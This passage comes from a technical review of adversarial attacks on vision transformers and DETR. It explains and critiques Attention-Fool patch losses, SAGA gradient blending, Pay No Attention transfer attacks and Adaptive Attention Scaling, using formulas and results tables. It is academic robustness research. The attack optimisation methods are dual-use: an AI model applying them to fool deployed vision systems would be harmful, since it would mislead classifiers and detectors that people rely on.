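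The proof needs tokens that grow without limit, and Kim and colleagues point out that attention becomes Lipschitz as soon as its inputs are bounded. Layer normalisation bounds them in a ViT. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise describes dot-product attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz. The proof also tracks how changing a token affects that token's own query, while an adversarial patch does much of its damage by changing a key that other queries attend to. A high worst-case rate of change also does not imply that a given attack will work, as *Corrupting Attention* acknowledges when it cites the theorem as motivation.

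For bounded tokens, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a finite limit. If no token is longer than $R$, and $M = W_KW_Q^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ combines the two projections, then a head that reads $n$ tokens satisfies

$$K \le \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{\|M\|_2^2R^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

The limit on sensitivity grows like the square root of the number of tokens. In BERT, a language model, sensitivity grew more slowly on real text, roughly like the fourth root. It grew like the square root on inputs built to make sensitivity as high as possible.

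Their analysis of very large tokens is more relevant to patch attacks. The softmax is then fully saturated, and sensitivity comes close to its maximum when a constant fraction of the other tokens attend to a single token. If all $n$ queries copy one token, moving its value by a distance of 1 moves every output by 1, for a total distance of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 14 in a ViT with 197 tokens. So an attacker who has directed attention to one token can change the outputs greatly by changing that token's value, even though the attention weights no longer respond.

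Two papers suggest ways to limit this sensitivity. Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which computes scores from the distance between a query and a key and is Lipschitz if both use the same projection. They used it to model text but did not test it against attacks. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a tighter local bound that depends on how a head distributes its attention, and turned it into a training penalty.

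### Losses on the scores

Attention-Fool measures how strongly the queries match the patch's key. If the patch occupies token $p$, the loss for head $h$ of layer $l$ is the average score that this key receives,

$$L_{kq}^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ip}^{(l,h)},$$

which the attacker maximises. The derivative with respect to each score is always $1/n$, even where the patch currently gets almost none of a query's attention. That removes the flat stretch at the start. However, a score has no upper limit, so the loss continues to reward higher scores after the patch has captured a query completely.

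The attacker doesn't know in advance which heads are easiest to fool. A plain average might encourage small changes in all of them, so Lovisotto and colleagues combine the heads and layers with a smooth maximum:

$$L_{kq} = \log\sum_l\sum_h e^{L_{kq}^{(l,h)}}.$$

Heads that already match the patch well count for more in the gradient, though no head drops out entirely. Since some heads have much longer queries and keys than others, the researchers first divide each head's queries by their average length, and do the same for its keys:

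$$\bar{\mathbf{q}}_i = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_m\|\mathbf{q}_m\|_2}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{k}}_j = \frac{\mathbf{k}_j}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_m\|\mathbf{k}_m\|_2}.$$

A second version of the loss, $L_{kq*}$, uses only the score of the class token's query instead of averaging over all queries. The model predicts the label from the class token, so diverting that token's attention is the more direct approach. In both versions the attacker adds the attention loss to the cross-entropy and maximises the sum.

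The normalisation was essential. A strong version of PGD using cross-entropy alone cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% on clean images to 3.1%, but adding $L_{kq}$ without normalisation left it at 81.6%. The researchers think the losses of different heads were no longer comparable. The raw scores may also have outweighed the cross-entropy, much as Patch-Fool's attention loss did when Fu and colleagues simply added it.

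The smooth maximum mattered less. A plain average over heads and layers worked equally well on ViT-B, leaving 0.1% accuracy, and slightly better on DeiT-B, leaving 17.5% compared with 19.3%. The normalisation probably explains this. When a query and a key both have length 1, their score in a 64-dimensional head lies between −1/8 and 1/8, and over such a narrow range the smooth maximum behaves almost like an average. A hard maximum, which uses only the best head, was much worse and left ViT-B with 45.5% accuracy.

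Attacking one layer at a time gave erratic results. On ViT-B, the loss for layer 1 alone reduced accuracy to 0.0%, but the loss for layer 2 left it at 39.1%. On DeiT-B, attacking any single layer was less effective than using cross-entropy alone. Even the loss for layer 1, which has by far the largest singular value of the layers listed, left accuracy at 36.3%.

### One patch in the corner

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images and a 16 by 16 adversarial patch in the top left corner, aligned with the grid. The attacker ran PGD for 250 steps, with an initial step of 8 grey levels that shrank over time, and could reach any pixel value. A stronger version added momentum, which makes each step follow a running average of past gradients. Each gradient $\mathbf{g}^{(t)}$ first gets a length of 1:

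$$\mathbf{m}^{(t)} = \beta\,\mathbf{m}^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\frac{\mathbf{g}^{(t)}}{\|\mathbf{g}^{(t)}\|_2}.$$

The table gives robust accuracy in percent. Models marked 384 take 384×384-pixel images, so the patch covers 0.17% of the image instead of 0.5%.

| Model | Clean | PGD | PGD with $L_{kq*}$ | Momentum | Momentum with $L_{kq}$ | Momentum with $L_{kq*}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
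| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – | – |

On ViT-B, plain PGD leaves 13.5% of images correctly classified. Adding momentum lowers this to 3.1%, adding the class token loss instead lowers it to 2.6%, and adding both lowers it to 0.1%, or one image out of 1,000. This supports the claim that PGD had overestimated the model's robustness. But momentum alone gives most of the improvement while still using only cross-entropy, so ignoring the attention weights can't be the only reason PGD fell short.

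Attacking attention helps less on DeiT-B. Momentum lowers the model's accuracy by 19.2 points, and adding the class token loss lowers it by only another 3.7. The loss that targets all queries makes the attack slightly weaker. But on ViT-B-384, the class token loss lowers accuracy by a further 11.3 points after momentum, so the benefit of attacking attention depends heavily on the model.

Both Base models were harder to fool at higher resolution. A 384-pixel image has 577 tokens instead of 197, so the square-root bound would allow more sensitivity. But controlling one token evidently gives an attacker less influence when there are more tokens in total.

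Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that every transformer they tested is considerably less robust than ResNet50 to a patch in the corner. DeiT-B-384 is an exception under plain PGD, keeping 58.8% accuracy to the ResNet's 55.1%, but the conclusion holds once the attack uses momentum. The corner placement also favours the ResNet. Moving the patch to the centre cut its accuracy under the momentum attack from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B went from 3.1% to 2.4%. Gu and colleagues had found a similar contrast between CNNs and ViTs. With the patch at the centre, DeiT-B-384 kept at least 42.3% accuracy under every attack, more than the ResNet, but the patch covered only a third as large a share of its image as of the ResNet's.

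Attention-Fool also works when the patch covers only part of a token. A patch 12 pixels wide, which covers 56% of the token's area, reduced accuracy to 6.3% for ViT-B and 39.2% for DeiT-B. A patch 8 pixels wide reduced it to 50.1% for ViT-B and 65.3% for DeiT-B.

The new losses helped little when the attacker had to produce one particular label. With momentum, adding the class token loss to cross-entropy raised the success rate from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B. Without momentum, it lowered the rate on ViT-B from 30.0% to 19.5%. The researchers suspect that the two losses need different weights in this setting, because a targeted attack minimises cross-entropy, which can't fall below zero, while an untargeted attack maximises it, and it can grow indefinitely. They tried only one target label, so the results may partly reflect that choice.

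### The comparison with Patch-Fool's loss

Lovisotto and colleagues also ran Patch-Fool's attention loss on the same images. They made two changes to the original attack, fixing the patch in the corner and replacing the Adam optimiser with PGD and a momentum of 0.9. Their table places the results above those for plain PGD, which might suggest that plain PGD is the baseline. The fair comparison is with the other attacks that use momentum:

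| Loss, with momentum | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| Patch-Fool's loss | 17.5 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 52.9 | 68.2 |
| Attention-Fool's $L_{kq*}$ | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

The Attention-Fool paper takes Patch-Fool's poor results as confirmation that a loss on attention weights suffers from small gradients. The results don't fit that explanation well. If the attention term had almost no gradient, adding it to the cross-entropy would change little, and DeiT-B's accuracy under attack would stay at about 16.8%. It was 52.9%, so the attention term must have been strong enough to pull the attack away from causing errors.

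Fu and colleagues had seen the same failure on DeiT-B when they added the attention loss without gradient projection, and it disappeared once they used the projection. Lovisotto and colleagues mention only the two changes above and do not say whether they kept the projection, but the 52.9% figure looks much more like the result of an attack without it.

Even if they did keep the projection, PGD could have undone its effect by reducing every gradient to its signs. Suppose the cross-entropy gradient for two pixels is (1, −3), and the combined direction after projection is (13, 1). Their dot product is 10, so a step in that direction raises the cross-entropy. PGD would instead take the step (1, 1), whose dot product with the gradient is −2, so the cross-entropy would fall. The comparison therefore shows that Patch-Fool's loss works badly with PGD, but not whether attention weights are a worse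 target than scores.

*Corrupting Attention* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It attacks the object detector DETR with a faint perturbation spread over the whole image, using an objective with no detection loss, so there are no two losses to conflict. The researchers tried to cause the same disturbance of attention through the scores and through the weights. They measured the damage by the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which is 42.1 on clean images. When the aim was to spread attention evenly, attacking the scores reduced mAP to 0.97, while attacking the weights reduced it to 7.96. When the aim was to reverse the order of the scores, the figures were 1.28 and 7.45.

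These results support the main claim by Lovisotto and colleagues that scores are a better target than attention weights. Attacking the weights was still effective, destroying more than four fifths of the detector's performance in only ten steps. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to a single patch, because that attack can change every token a little, while a patch has to take attention away from tokens it doesn't control.

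### Missing objects in DETR

Lovisotto and colleagues also applied Attention-Fool to DETR. In this model, a CNN turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, a transformer encoder treats these vectors as tokens and relates them through self-attention, and a decoder predicts labelled boxes. DETR has no class token, so the attack used the loss over all queries. The researchers applied it only to the first encoder layer, because they suspected large outputs from the CNN make that layer fragile.

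They placed a patch near the top left corner of 100 photographs and ran 1,000 steps of PGD, trying to make the detector label every object as background. When computing mAP, they ignored any box that lay mostly under the patch, so the results measure how much the patch harms detection in the rest of the image. The table compares cross-entropy (CE), the attention loss, and both together. Each model's name includes its CNN, either ResNet50 or ResNet101, and DC5 marks versions with twice the grid resolution.

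| Model | Clean | CE, 64 px | Both, 64 px | Attention only, 64 px | CE, 48 px | Both, 48 px | Attention only, 48 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 | 42.08 | 34.88 | 42.19 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 | 27.69 | 18.94 | 32.60 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 | 37.89 | 9.80 | 12.85 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 | 41.32 | 17.05 | 17.55 |

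Adding the attention loss strengthened the attack in every case, including the tests with 56-pixel patches. On R101, a 64-pixel patch optimized with this loss made the detector miss nearly everything, though it covered less than 0.64% of the image. A patch of the same size optimized without the loss left an mAP of 31.76.

The attack on attention alone is more surprising because its objective does not use the detector's output. It beat cross-entropy in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and patch size. The researchers write that "fooling attention is all you need" to make DETR fail, which fits the results for the two detectors with a ResNet101. For those with a ResNet50, the advantage was at most 5.4 points and disappeared or reversed with the smallest patch. Alam and colleagues later designed attacks on deformable detectors that also work only by controlling where the queries attend, without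 using the correct labels or the detector's loss.

Small gradients can't fully explain why the attention loss helps so much here. In DC5-R50's first encoder layer, the ratio between the two routes is 0.21, several times higher than in the early layers of the ViTs, so an attack using cross-entropy should be able to exploit the attention route more easily. Other encoder layers are also vulnerable. When *Corrupting Attention* compared the six encoder layers of a DETR with a ResNet50, attacking the first reduced mAP to 3.60 and attacking the last reduced it to 0.97, although that attack could change the whole image.

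In a final test, Lovisotto and colleagues checked whether the damage came from the single token at which the attack had aimed all queries. The grid has at least 625 tokens, or 2,500 in the DC5 versions. They replaced the targeted token with the one from the clean image and left the rest of the attacked image as it was. For the 64-pixel patches made with both losses, R101 recovered from 2.07 to 48.85 and DC5-R50 from 7.34 to 52.92, nearly their clean performance. For patches made with cross-entropy alone, the replacement changed little, and DC5-R50 stayed at 17.5.

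This is stronger evidence than an attention map, because removing the suspected cause also removes most of the damage. It also suggests that a patch made with cross-entropy harms the model through other tokens. The replacement can't separate the effect of the token's key from that of its value, since restoring a cell of the grid restores both. The attack on attention alone fills part of that gap, because it optimised only the attention scores, and replacing the same token brought R101 back from 2.05 to 50.71.

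## Weighting or dropping the attention gradient: SAGA and Pay No Attention

While Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool give the attacker a new objective to maximise, two attacks from 2021 keep the ordinary classification loss and change its gradient. In the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), Mahmood and colleagues multiply a ViT's gradient by a map of its attention and add the gradient of a CNN, to fool both models with one faint perturbation. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces Pay No Attention (PNA), which discards the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights. PNA uses a known ViT to make images that also fool models the attacker has never seen.

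### Why a ViT and a CNN looked safe together

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. To measure it, Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images that both models in a pair classified correctly. They attacked one model, changing pixel values by at most about 16 grey levels, and counted how many of the altered images fooled the other. They tried FGSM, PGD and an attack with momentum, and kept the highest of the three transfer rates. The table gives some of their ImageNet results, in percent.

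| Attacked model | Fools ViT-L/16 | Fools ViT-L/16 (512 px) | Fools BiT-152x4 | Fools ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1 | 39.6 | 27.4 | 44.0 |
| ViT-L/16 (512 px) | 43.4 | – | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| BiT-50x1 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| BiT-152x4 | 7.6 | 13.5 | – | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 24.4 | – |

Across all the pairs they tested on ImageNet, adversarial examples made on a CNN fooled a ViT 8% to 27% of the time, and those made on a ViT fooled a CNN 23% to 44% of the time. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same asymmetry between ViT-B/16 and Inception-v3, a CNN, for every attack it compares.

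One explanation is that CNNs and ViTs rely on different parts of the image. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) covered the regions most important to a ResNet-18 with random noise. This cut the accuracy of CNNs by up to 30%, but that of ViTs by less than 10%. But Gu and colleagues found that ViTs tolerate noisy patches better in general, so the noise might have hurt them less wherever it was placed. Covering the regions most important to a ViT would be a useful control. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that perturbations computed for a ViT look quite unlike those computed for a ResNet, and Shao and colleagues' frequency tests suggest why.

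Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because examples made on one BiT fooled the other only about a quarter of the time, and examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 more often than they fooled the 512-pixel ViT. Training also matters. In a CIFAR-10 test, Mahmood and colleagues let the attacker use a tenth of the training data to train a substitute for ViT-L/16. Under attack, ViT-L/16 kept 84.4% accuracy when the substitute was a CNN and 92.4% when it was a small ViT trained from scratch. It kept only 53.0% when the small ViT was pretrained on the large dataset ImageNet-21k, as ViT-L/16 was.

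Low transfer between ViTs and CNNs suggests a simple defence, which is to keep one of each and pick one at random to classify each image. Suppose an attacker targets only the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 and fools it every time. Only 26.3% of those images also fool BiT-152x4, so the average success rate is (100 + 26.3) / 2, or about 63%. Against this attacker, the ensemble seems to raise robust accuracy from 0% to 37% without reducing clean accuracy. But a white-box attacker also has BiT-152x4's weights and can target both models, which this calculation ignores.

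### How SAGA blends two gradients

SAGA moves every pixel by a fixed step $\epsilon_s$ in the direction given by the sign of a blended gradient:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(i+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(i)} + \epsilon_s\,\text{sgn}\left(G_{\text{blend}}(\mathbf{x}^{(i)})\right),$$

$$G_{\text{blend}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k \in K} \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \mathbf{x}} + \sum_{v \in V} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial \mathbf{x}}.$$

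$K$ is the set of CNNs in the ensemble and $V$ the set of ViTs. $L_k$ and $L_v$ are their losses on the true label, and the attacker chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_v$ to balance the models. The attention map $\phi_v$ comes from attention rollout, the method that Gu and colleagues used to draw their maps. With $A_{l,h}$ for the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $n_h$ heads in each of $n_l$ layers,

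$$\phi_v = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{n_l}\left[\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{h=1}^{n_h}\left(0.5\,A_{l,h} + 0.5\,I\right)\right]\right) \odot \mathbf{x}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token that bypasses attention. The formula omits the step that turns the resulting token matrix into a map the size of the image.

The attention map $\phi_v$ can shrink or enlarge the ViT's gradient at a pixel but can't reverse it, because attention weights and pixel values are never negative. SAGA then keeps only the sign, so the map would make practically no difference to an attack on a single ViT. With a ViT and a CNN, it matters only where their gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the ViT's loss at a rate of 2 and lowers the CNN's at a rate of 1, and the two models are weighted equally. If $\phi_v$ is 0.8 there, the ViT's term is 1.6 and the pixel moves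 up. If it is 0.1, the term is 0.2 and the pixel moves down. Where the gradients conflict, the pixel therefore tends to follow the ViT's gradient if the ViT's attention there is high, and the CNN's otherwise.

Mahmood and colleagues tested the attack on ensembles of ViT-L/16 and a large BiT. The table gives the ensemble's robust accuracy, in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
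| PGD on one model | 40.8 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Momentum attack on one model | 27.6 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| Both gradients, without weights or attention map | 47.5 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| SAGA | 26.0 | 15.6 | 8.2 |

On ImageNet, SAGA leaves the ensemble with 20 points less accuracy than the next best attack does, but on CIFAR-10 it barely improves on attacking one model with momentum. A separate table in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* lists the ensemble's ImageNet accuracy under SAGA as 12.7% instead of 8.2%. Either figure is low enough to rule out the ensemble as a defence against an attacker who knows both models.

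The choice of weights $\alpha$ is critical. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the BiT kept 0.1% accuracy and the ViT 94.9%, so the attack had little effect on the ViT. Weights of 0.9998 for the ViT and 0.0002 for the BiT gave accuracies of 27.3% and 24.7%. When ResNet-164 replaced the BiT, the best weights were almost the reverse, 0.01 for the ViT and 0.99 for the ResNet, and the ensemble kept 15.0% accuracy.

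How much the attention map contributes is unknown. The supplement's results for equal weights match those of the simple blend to within a tenth of a point on all three datasets, so both probably come from the same experiment, run without the map. If so, the paper has no test of tuned weights without the map. Since the weights alone can shift an attack from one model to the other, they could account for most of SAGA's advantage.

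Later work kept the blending and extended it to other defences. *Auto SAGA* attacks mixtures of ViTs, CNNs and spiking neural networks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) points out that Auto SAGA doesn't account for defences that randomly transform the image, and adds gradient estimates that do. *Pelta* (2023) is a defence that hides some of the gradients SAGA needs.

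The ensemble did better when the attacker knew neither model. Against RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, the ensemble kept 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 25.9% for a ViT-L/16 alone. Random selection may account for some of the difference, because the same query can return different labels and mislead the search.

### Pay No Attention

An attacker who can't see the target's weights can still run a white-box attack on a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that the result transfers. PNA changes how the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient. Of the two routes that the product rule separates in an attention head, PNA keeps only the one through the values:

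$$d\mathbf{o}_i \approx \sum_j a_{ij}\,d\mathbf{v}_j.$$

The surrogate still computes its attention weights afresh from the altered image at every step. The attacker just treats them as constants when backpropagating.

Wei and colleagues argue that the gradient through the attention weights is too specific to the surrogate, so attacks that use it overfit to that model. To test this, they divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping or skipping each group's attention gradient. They ran ten steps on 2,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16 grey levels. Transfer to other models fell as they kept more of the attention gradient, from a success rate of 42.47% when they skipped all of it to 29.92% when they kept all of it.

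This effect is surprisingly large, given that Lovisotto and colleagues found the attention gradient to be small in most layers. But even a small term can flip the sign of a pixel's gradient where the larger terms nearly cancel.

The full attack has two further parts. PatchOut applies the perturbation to only 130 randomly chosen image patches out of 196 at each step, so that the attack can't depend on one particular combination of patches. A second term in the objective rewards a longer perturbation within the same limit per pixel:

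$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{M} \odot \delta,\; y) + \lambda\|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

$\mathbf{M}$ is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The table gives success rates (%) on unseen models, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

| Parts used | ViTs | CNNs | Robustly trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
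| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| Length term | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
| PatchOut and length term | 48.82 | 24.55 | 14.67 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

PNA is the most useful single part, and adding it to the other two still raises success by 10 points on ViTs and almost 12 on CNNs. The baseline is slightly uncertain, since the attack without any of the parts scores 26.97% here and 29.92% in the path experiment. The baseline is also weak, as momentum alone reaches 49.10% on ViTs, more than PNA alone. The full attack with momentum reaches 59.70%.

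The full attack fooled unseen ViTs 58.67% of the time, ordinary CNNs 42.61% and robustly trained CNNs 22.38%, averaged over four surrogate models. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that ViTs and CNNs may be less different than people suspect. Mahmood and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from transfer rates that were not much lower.

### Scaling the gradient instead of dropping it

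*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) proposed a less drastic method, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT). ATT roughly halves the most extreme token gradients in each layer, with a small correction that keeps their variance similar from one layer to the next. An earlier method, token gradient regularisation (TGR), set those gradients to zero. ATT sets the attention gradient to zero only in the deeper layers and scales it down in the earlier ones. It also replaces PatchOut's random choice of patches with one that tends to keep the more important patches.

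With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, momentum in every attack and no patches left out, PNA raised the average success rate on unseen ViTs from 49.9% to 62.8%. TGR reached 69.8% and ATT 77.4%. Two other results suggest attention gradients are not uniquely harmful. With Visformer-S, a shallower surrogate, ATT transferred best when it did not cut off attention in any layer. On ViT-B/16, adjusting only the attention gradients gave 70.4%, only slightly better than the 67.8% from adjusting only the MLP gradients. The benefit may come largely from reducing extreme gradients in any part of the network.

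*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks these attacks under the same conditions, again with a ViT surrogate and a limit of 16 grey levels. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | The surrogate itself | ResNet-50 | Swin | Average of 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 95.3 | 47.3 | 64.2 | 53.6 |
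| TGR | 99.8 | 57.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| ATT | 100.0 | 61.1 | 81.6 | 63.9 |
| LL2S | 99.3 | 76.8 | 92.7 | 75.6 |

The averages include the surrogate and five defences, so they aren't pure transfer rates. LL2S, the strongest attack with a ViT surrogate, also changes the forward pass. It makes attention sparser and shuffles the heads, so the attacker optimises against many variants of the surrogate.

These results also weaken the original argument for the ensemble. In 2021, examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, while LL2S reached 76.8% at almost the same limit. In the other direction, the benchmark's standard momentum attack on ResNet-50 fooled the ViT 14.5% of the time, but an attack that first fine-tunes the ResNet reached 75.3%. An attacker may no longer need SAGA, or the second model's weights, to fool both models.

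### Whether the two attacks conflict

SAGA and PNA are compatible. SAGA computes the full gradient, including the derivative through the attention weights, and then multiplies it by the attention map. PNA drops that derivative but keeps the weights $a_{ij}$, so a token that receives more attention still gets more of the gradient. SAGA's attention map comes from rollout, which multiplies these same weights across layers. An attacker could compute the ViT's gradient with PNA and then blend it as SAGA does, though neither paper tests this.

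SAGA has to fool two known models, so overfitting to them does no harm, whereas PNA has to fool unknown models, and a gradient that helps against the surrogate may not help against the target, or may even hurt. PNA's results therefore don't contradict those of Attention-Fool, which attacks attention in a model the attacker knows. In Ming and colleagues' tests, PNA fooled the surrogate, ViT-B/16, 100% of the time, but so did the plain momentum attack. With a limit of 16 grey levels, the surrogate is too easy to fool to tell whether dropping the attention gradient weakens a white-box attack, but tests with a much smaller limit would show this.

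Attacks differ more sharply in which parts of the image they target. SAGA gives the ViT's gradient more weight where its attention is high. For attacks on unknown models, Zou and colleagues add a gradient computed after covering each surrogate's most important regions with noise, reasoning that other models may rely on the remaining regions. Their attack fooled unseen ViTs 46.7% of the time and unseen CNNs 51.0%, compared with 32.9% and 42.3% for the best earlier ensemble attack. It also rescales gradients inside the surrogates, so targeting the extra regions may not explain all of the improvement.

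## Gradients lost to rounding in the softmax: Adaptive Attention Scaling

PNA deliberately discards the attention gradient. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024), Jain and Dutta argued that part of this gradient is already lost to rounding. When one attention score is far above the rest, the softmax rounds the other weights to zero, and the gradient through them disappears. They believe this masks the gradients of ViTs, so that PGD and even stronger attacks overestimate robustness. Their remedy, Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), shrinks the attention scores before the attack begins. AAS produces lower robust accuracy, but rounding is probably not the reason, and the lower figures appear to come from a slightly different model from the one that was trained.

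### When an exponential becomes zero

Software usually subtracts the largest score from every score before computing a softmax. The largest exponential is then $e^0 = 1$, and the second largest is $e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the top two scores. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. Since $e^{-104}$ is less than half of that, the computer rounds it to zero, which is called underflow. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) put the threshold for $\Delta$ at about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic, 17 in 16-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

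Yu and Xu studied the softmax at the end of a classifier, which turns the scores for the labels into probabilities. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(z_i - z_y),$$

where $z_i$ is the score of label $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. If every wrong label's probability underflows, the whole gradient is zero and PGD can't move. This happened on a CNN defence called Neural level sets, whose gaps ran into the thousands. PGD left it with 79.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Yu and Xu divided the label scores by the current gap, the same attack left 40.06%.

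A ViT also has a softmax in every attention block, so Jain and Dutta conjectured that rounding must affect it more. They plotted the gaps between the top two attention scores in an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. The gaps reached about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and several hundred in the last. In 32-bit arithmetic, the second-largest attention weight would therefore never underflow in the first block but often could in the last.

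### Finding a factor for every block

AAS multiplies the attention scores in each block by a factor $\lambda$ between $10^{-7}$ and 1. Gu and colleagues' smoothed attention is the same operation with $\lambda = 1/T$, but they proposed it as a defence.

One option is to try a few values and use the best one in every block. Testing every combination of values across 12 blocks would take far too long, so AAS learns the factors by gradient ascent. If $S$ is the current set of factors, $S'$ a changed set, and $f_l^S(\mathbf{x})$ the output of block $l$ under the factors $S$, the objective is

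$$\max_{S'}\; \sum_{l} \frac{\|f_l^{S'}(\mathbf{x}) - f_l^{S}(\mathbf{x})\|_2}{\|f_l^{S'}(\mathbf{x})\|_2\,\|f_l^{S}(\mathbf{x})\|_2}.$$

For each batch of clean training images, the algorithm draws random noise, takes ten steps that increase this distance, and clips the factors to the allowed range after every step. The attacker then runs PGD or another attack on the model with the new factors.

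The objective rewards factors that change the model's internal features, and has no term for underflow, the size of the gaps or the success of the attack. Jain and Dutta justify it by analogy with LPIPS, a measure of the perceived difference between two images. They expect that maximising a perceptual distance will improve the gradients, because robust models tend to have gradients that resemble the image's content. But the human studies behind LPIPS give little support for this use, because AAS compares two networks on one image rather than two images in one network, as LPIPS does.

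The initial noise is also large for such a narrow range. If the factors start at 1, the noise alone would return half of them to the upper limit of 1 and push about one in six to the lower limit. A comparison with random factors would show how much the search contributes. Jain and Dutta did compare objectives for choosing the factors, and feature distance worked best. It left 58.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.13% for cross-entropy and 59.43% for a fixed factor of 0.01.

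The search takes little compute. In the paper's supplementary material, 1,000 training images gave nearly the same result on CIFAR-10 as all 50,000, and the extra step made a PGD attack take about 5% longer.

### Which model the images have to fool

The main tests attacked an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. PGD-100 is PGD with 100 steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) replaces cross-entropy with the difference between the scores of the true label and the highest-scoring wrong label. GAMA uses a similar margin and, in its early steps, also pushes the model's output away from its output on the clean image. The table gives accuracy in percent. The fixed factor is the one that worked best with GAMA.

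| Dataset and attack | Original factors | Fixed factor | Learned factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 87.43 | 87.01 | 87.31 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | 61.10 | 59.43 | 58.01 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 59.98 | 58.13 | 57.73 |
| CIFAR-10, GAMA | 59.78 | 58.16 | 57.61 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 62.47 | 61.42 | 62.03 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-100 | 30.01 | 27.76 | 27.02 |
| CIFAR-100, GAMA | 28.97 | 26.64 | 26.08 |
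| ImageNet-100, clean | 68.03 | 67.36 | 67.84 |
| ImageNet-100, PGD-100 | 29.75 | 27.03 | 26.12 |
| ImageNet-100, GAMA | 28.07 | 26.15 | 25.64 |

Learned factors lower robust accuracy under GAMA by 2.2 to 2.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the reduction under PGD-100 grows from 3.1 points at 8 grey levels to 7.6 at 16. Even 1,000 steps of PGD on the original model lower accuracy less than the attack with AAS does.

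The clean accuracies differ because these are different models. Jain and Dutta explain in the supplement that they train the ViT, set the factors using training images, and then give the attacker the rescaled model with the factors fixed. This suggests that they also scored the attacked images on the rescaled model. If so, the fall from 61.10% to 58.01% is a difference in robustness between two models under the same attack. It doesn't show that AAS helps an attacker against the original model. To use AAS that way, the attacker would have to craft the images on the rescaled model and then try them on the original, a transfer attack like those that use PNA.

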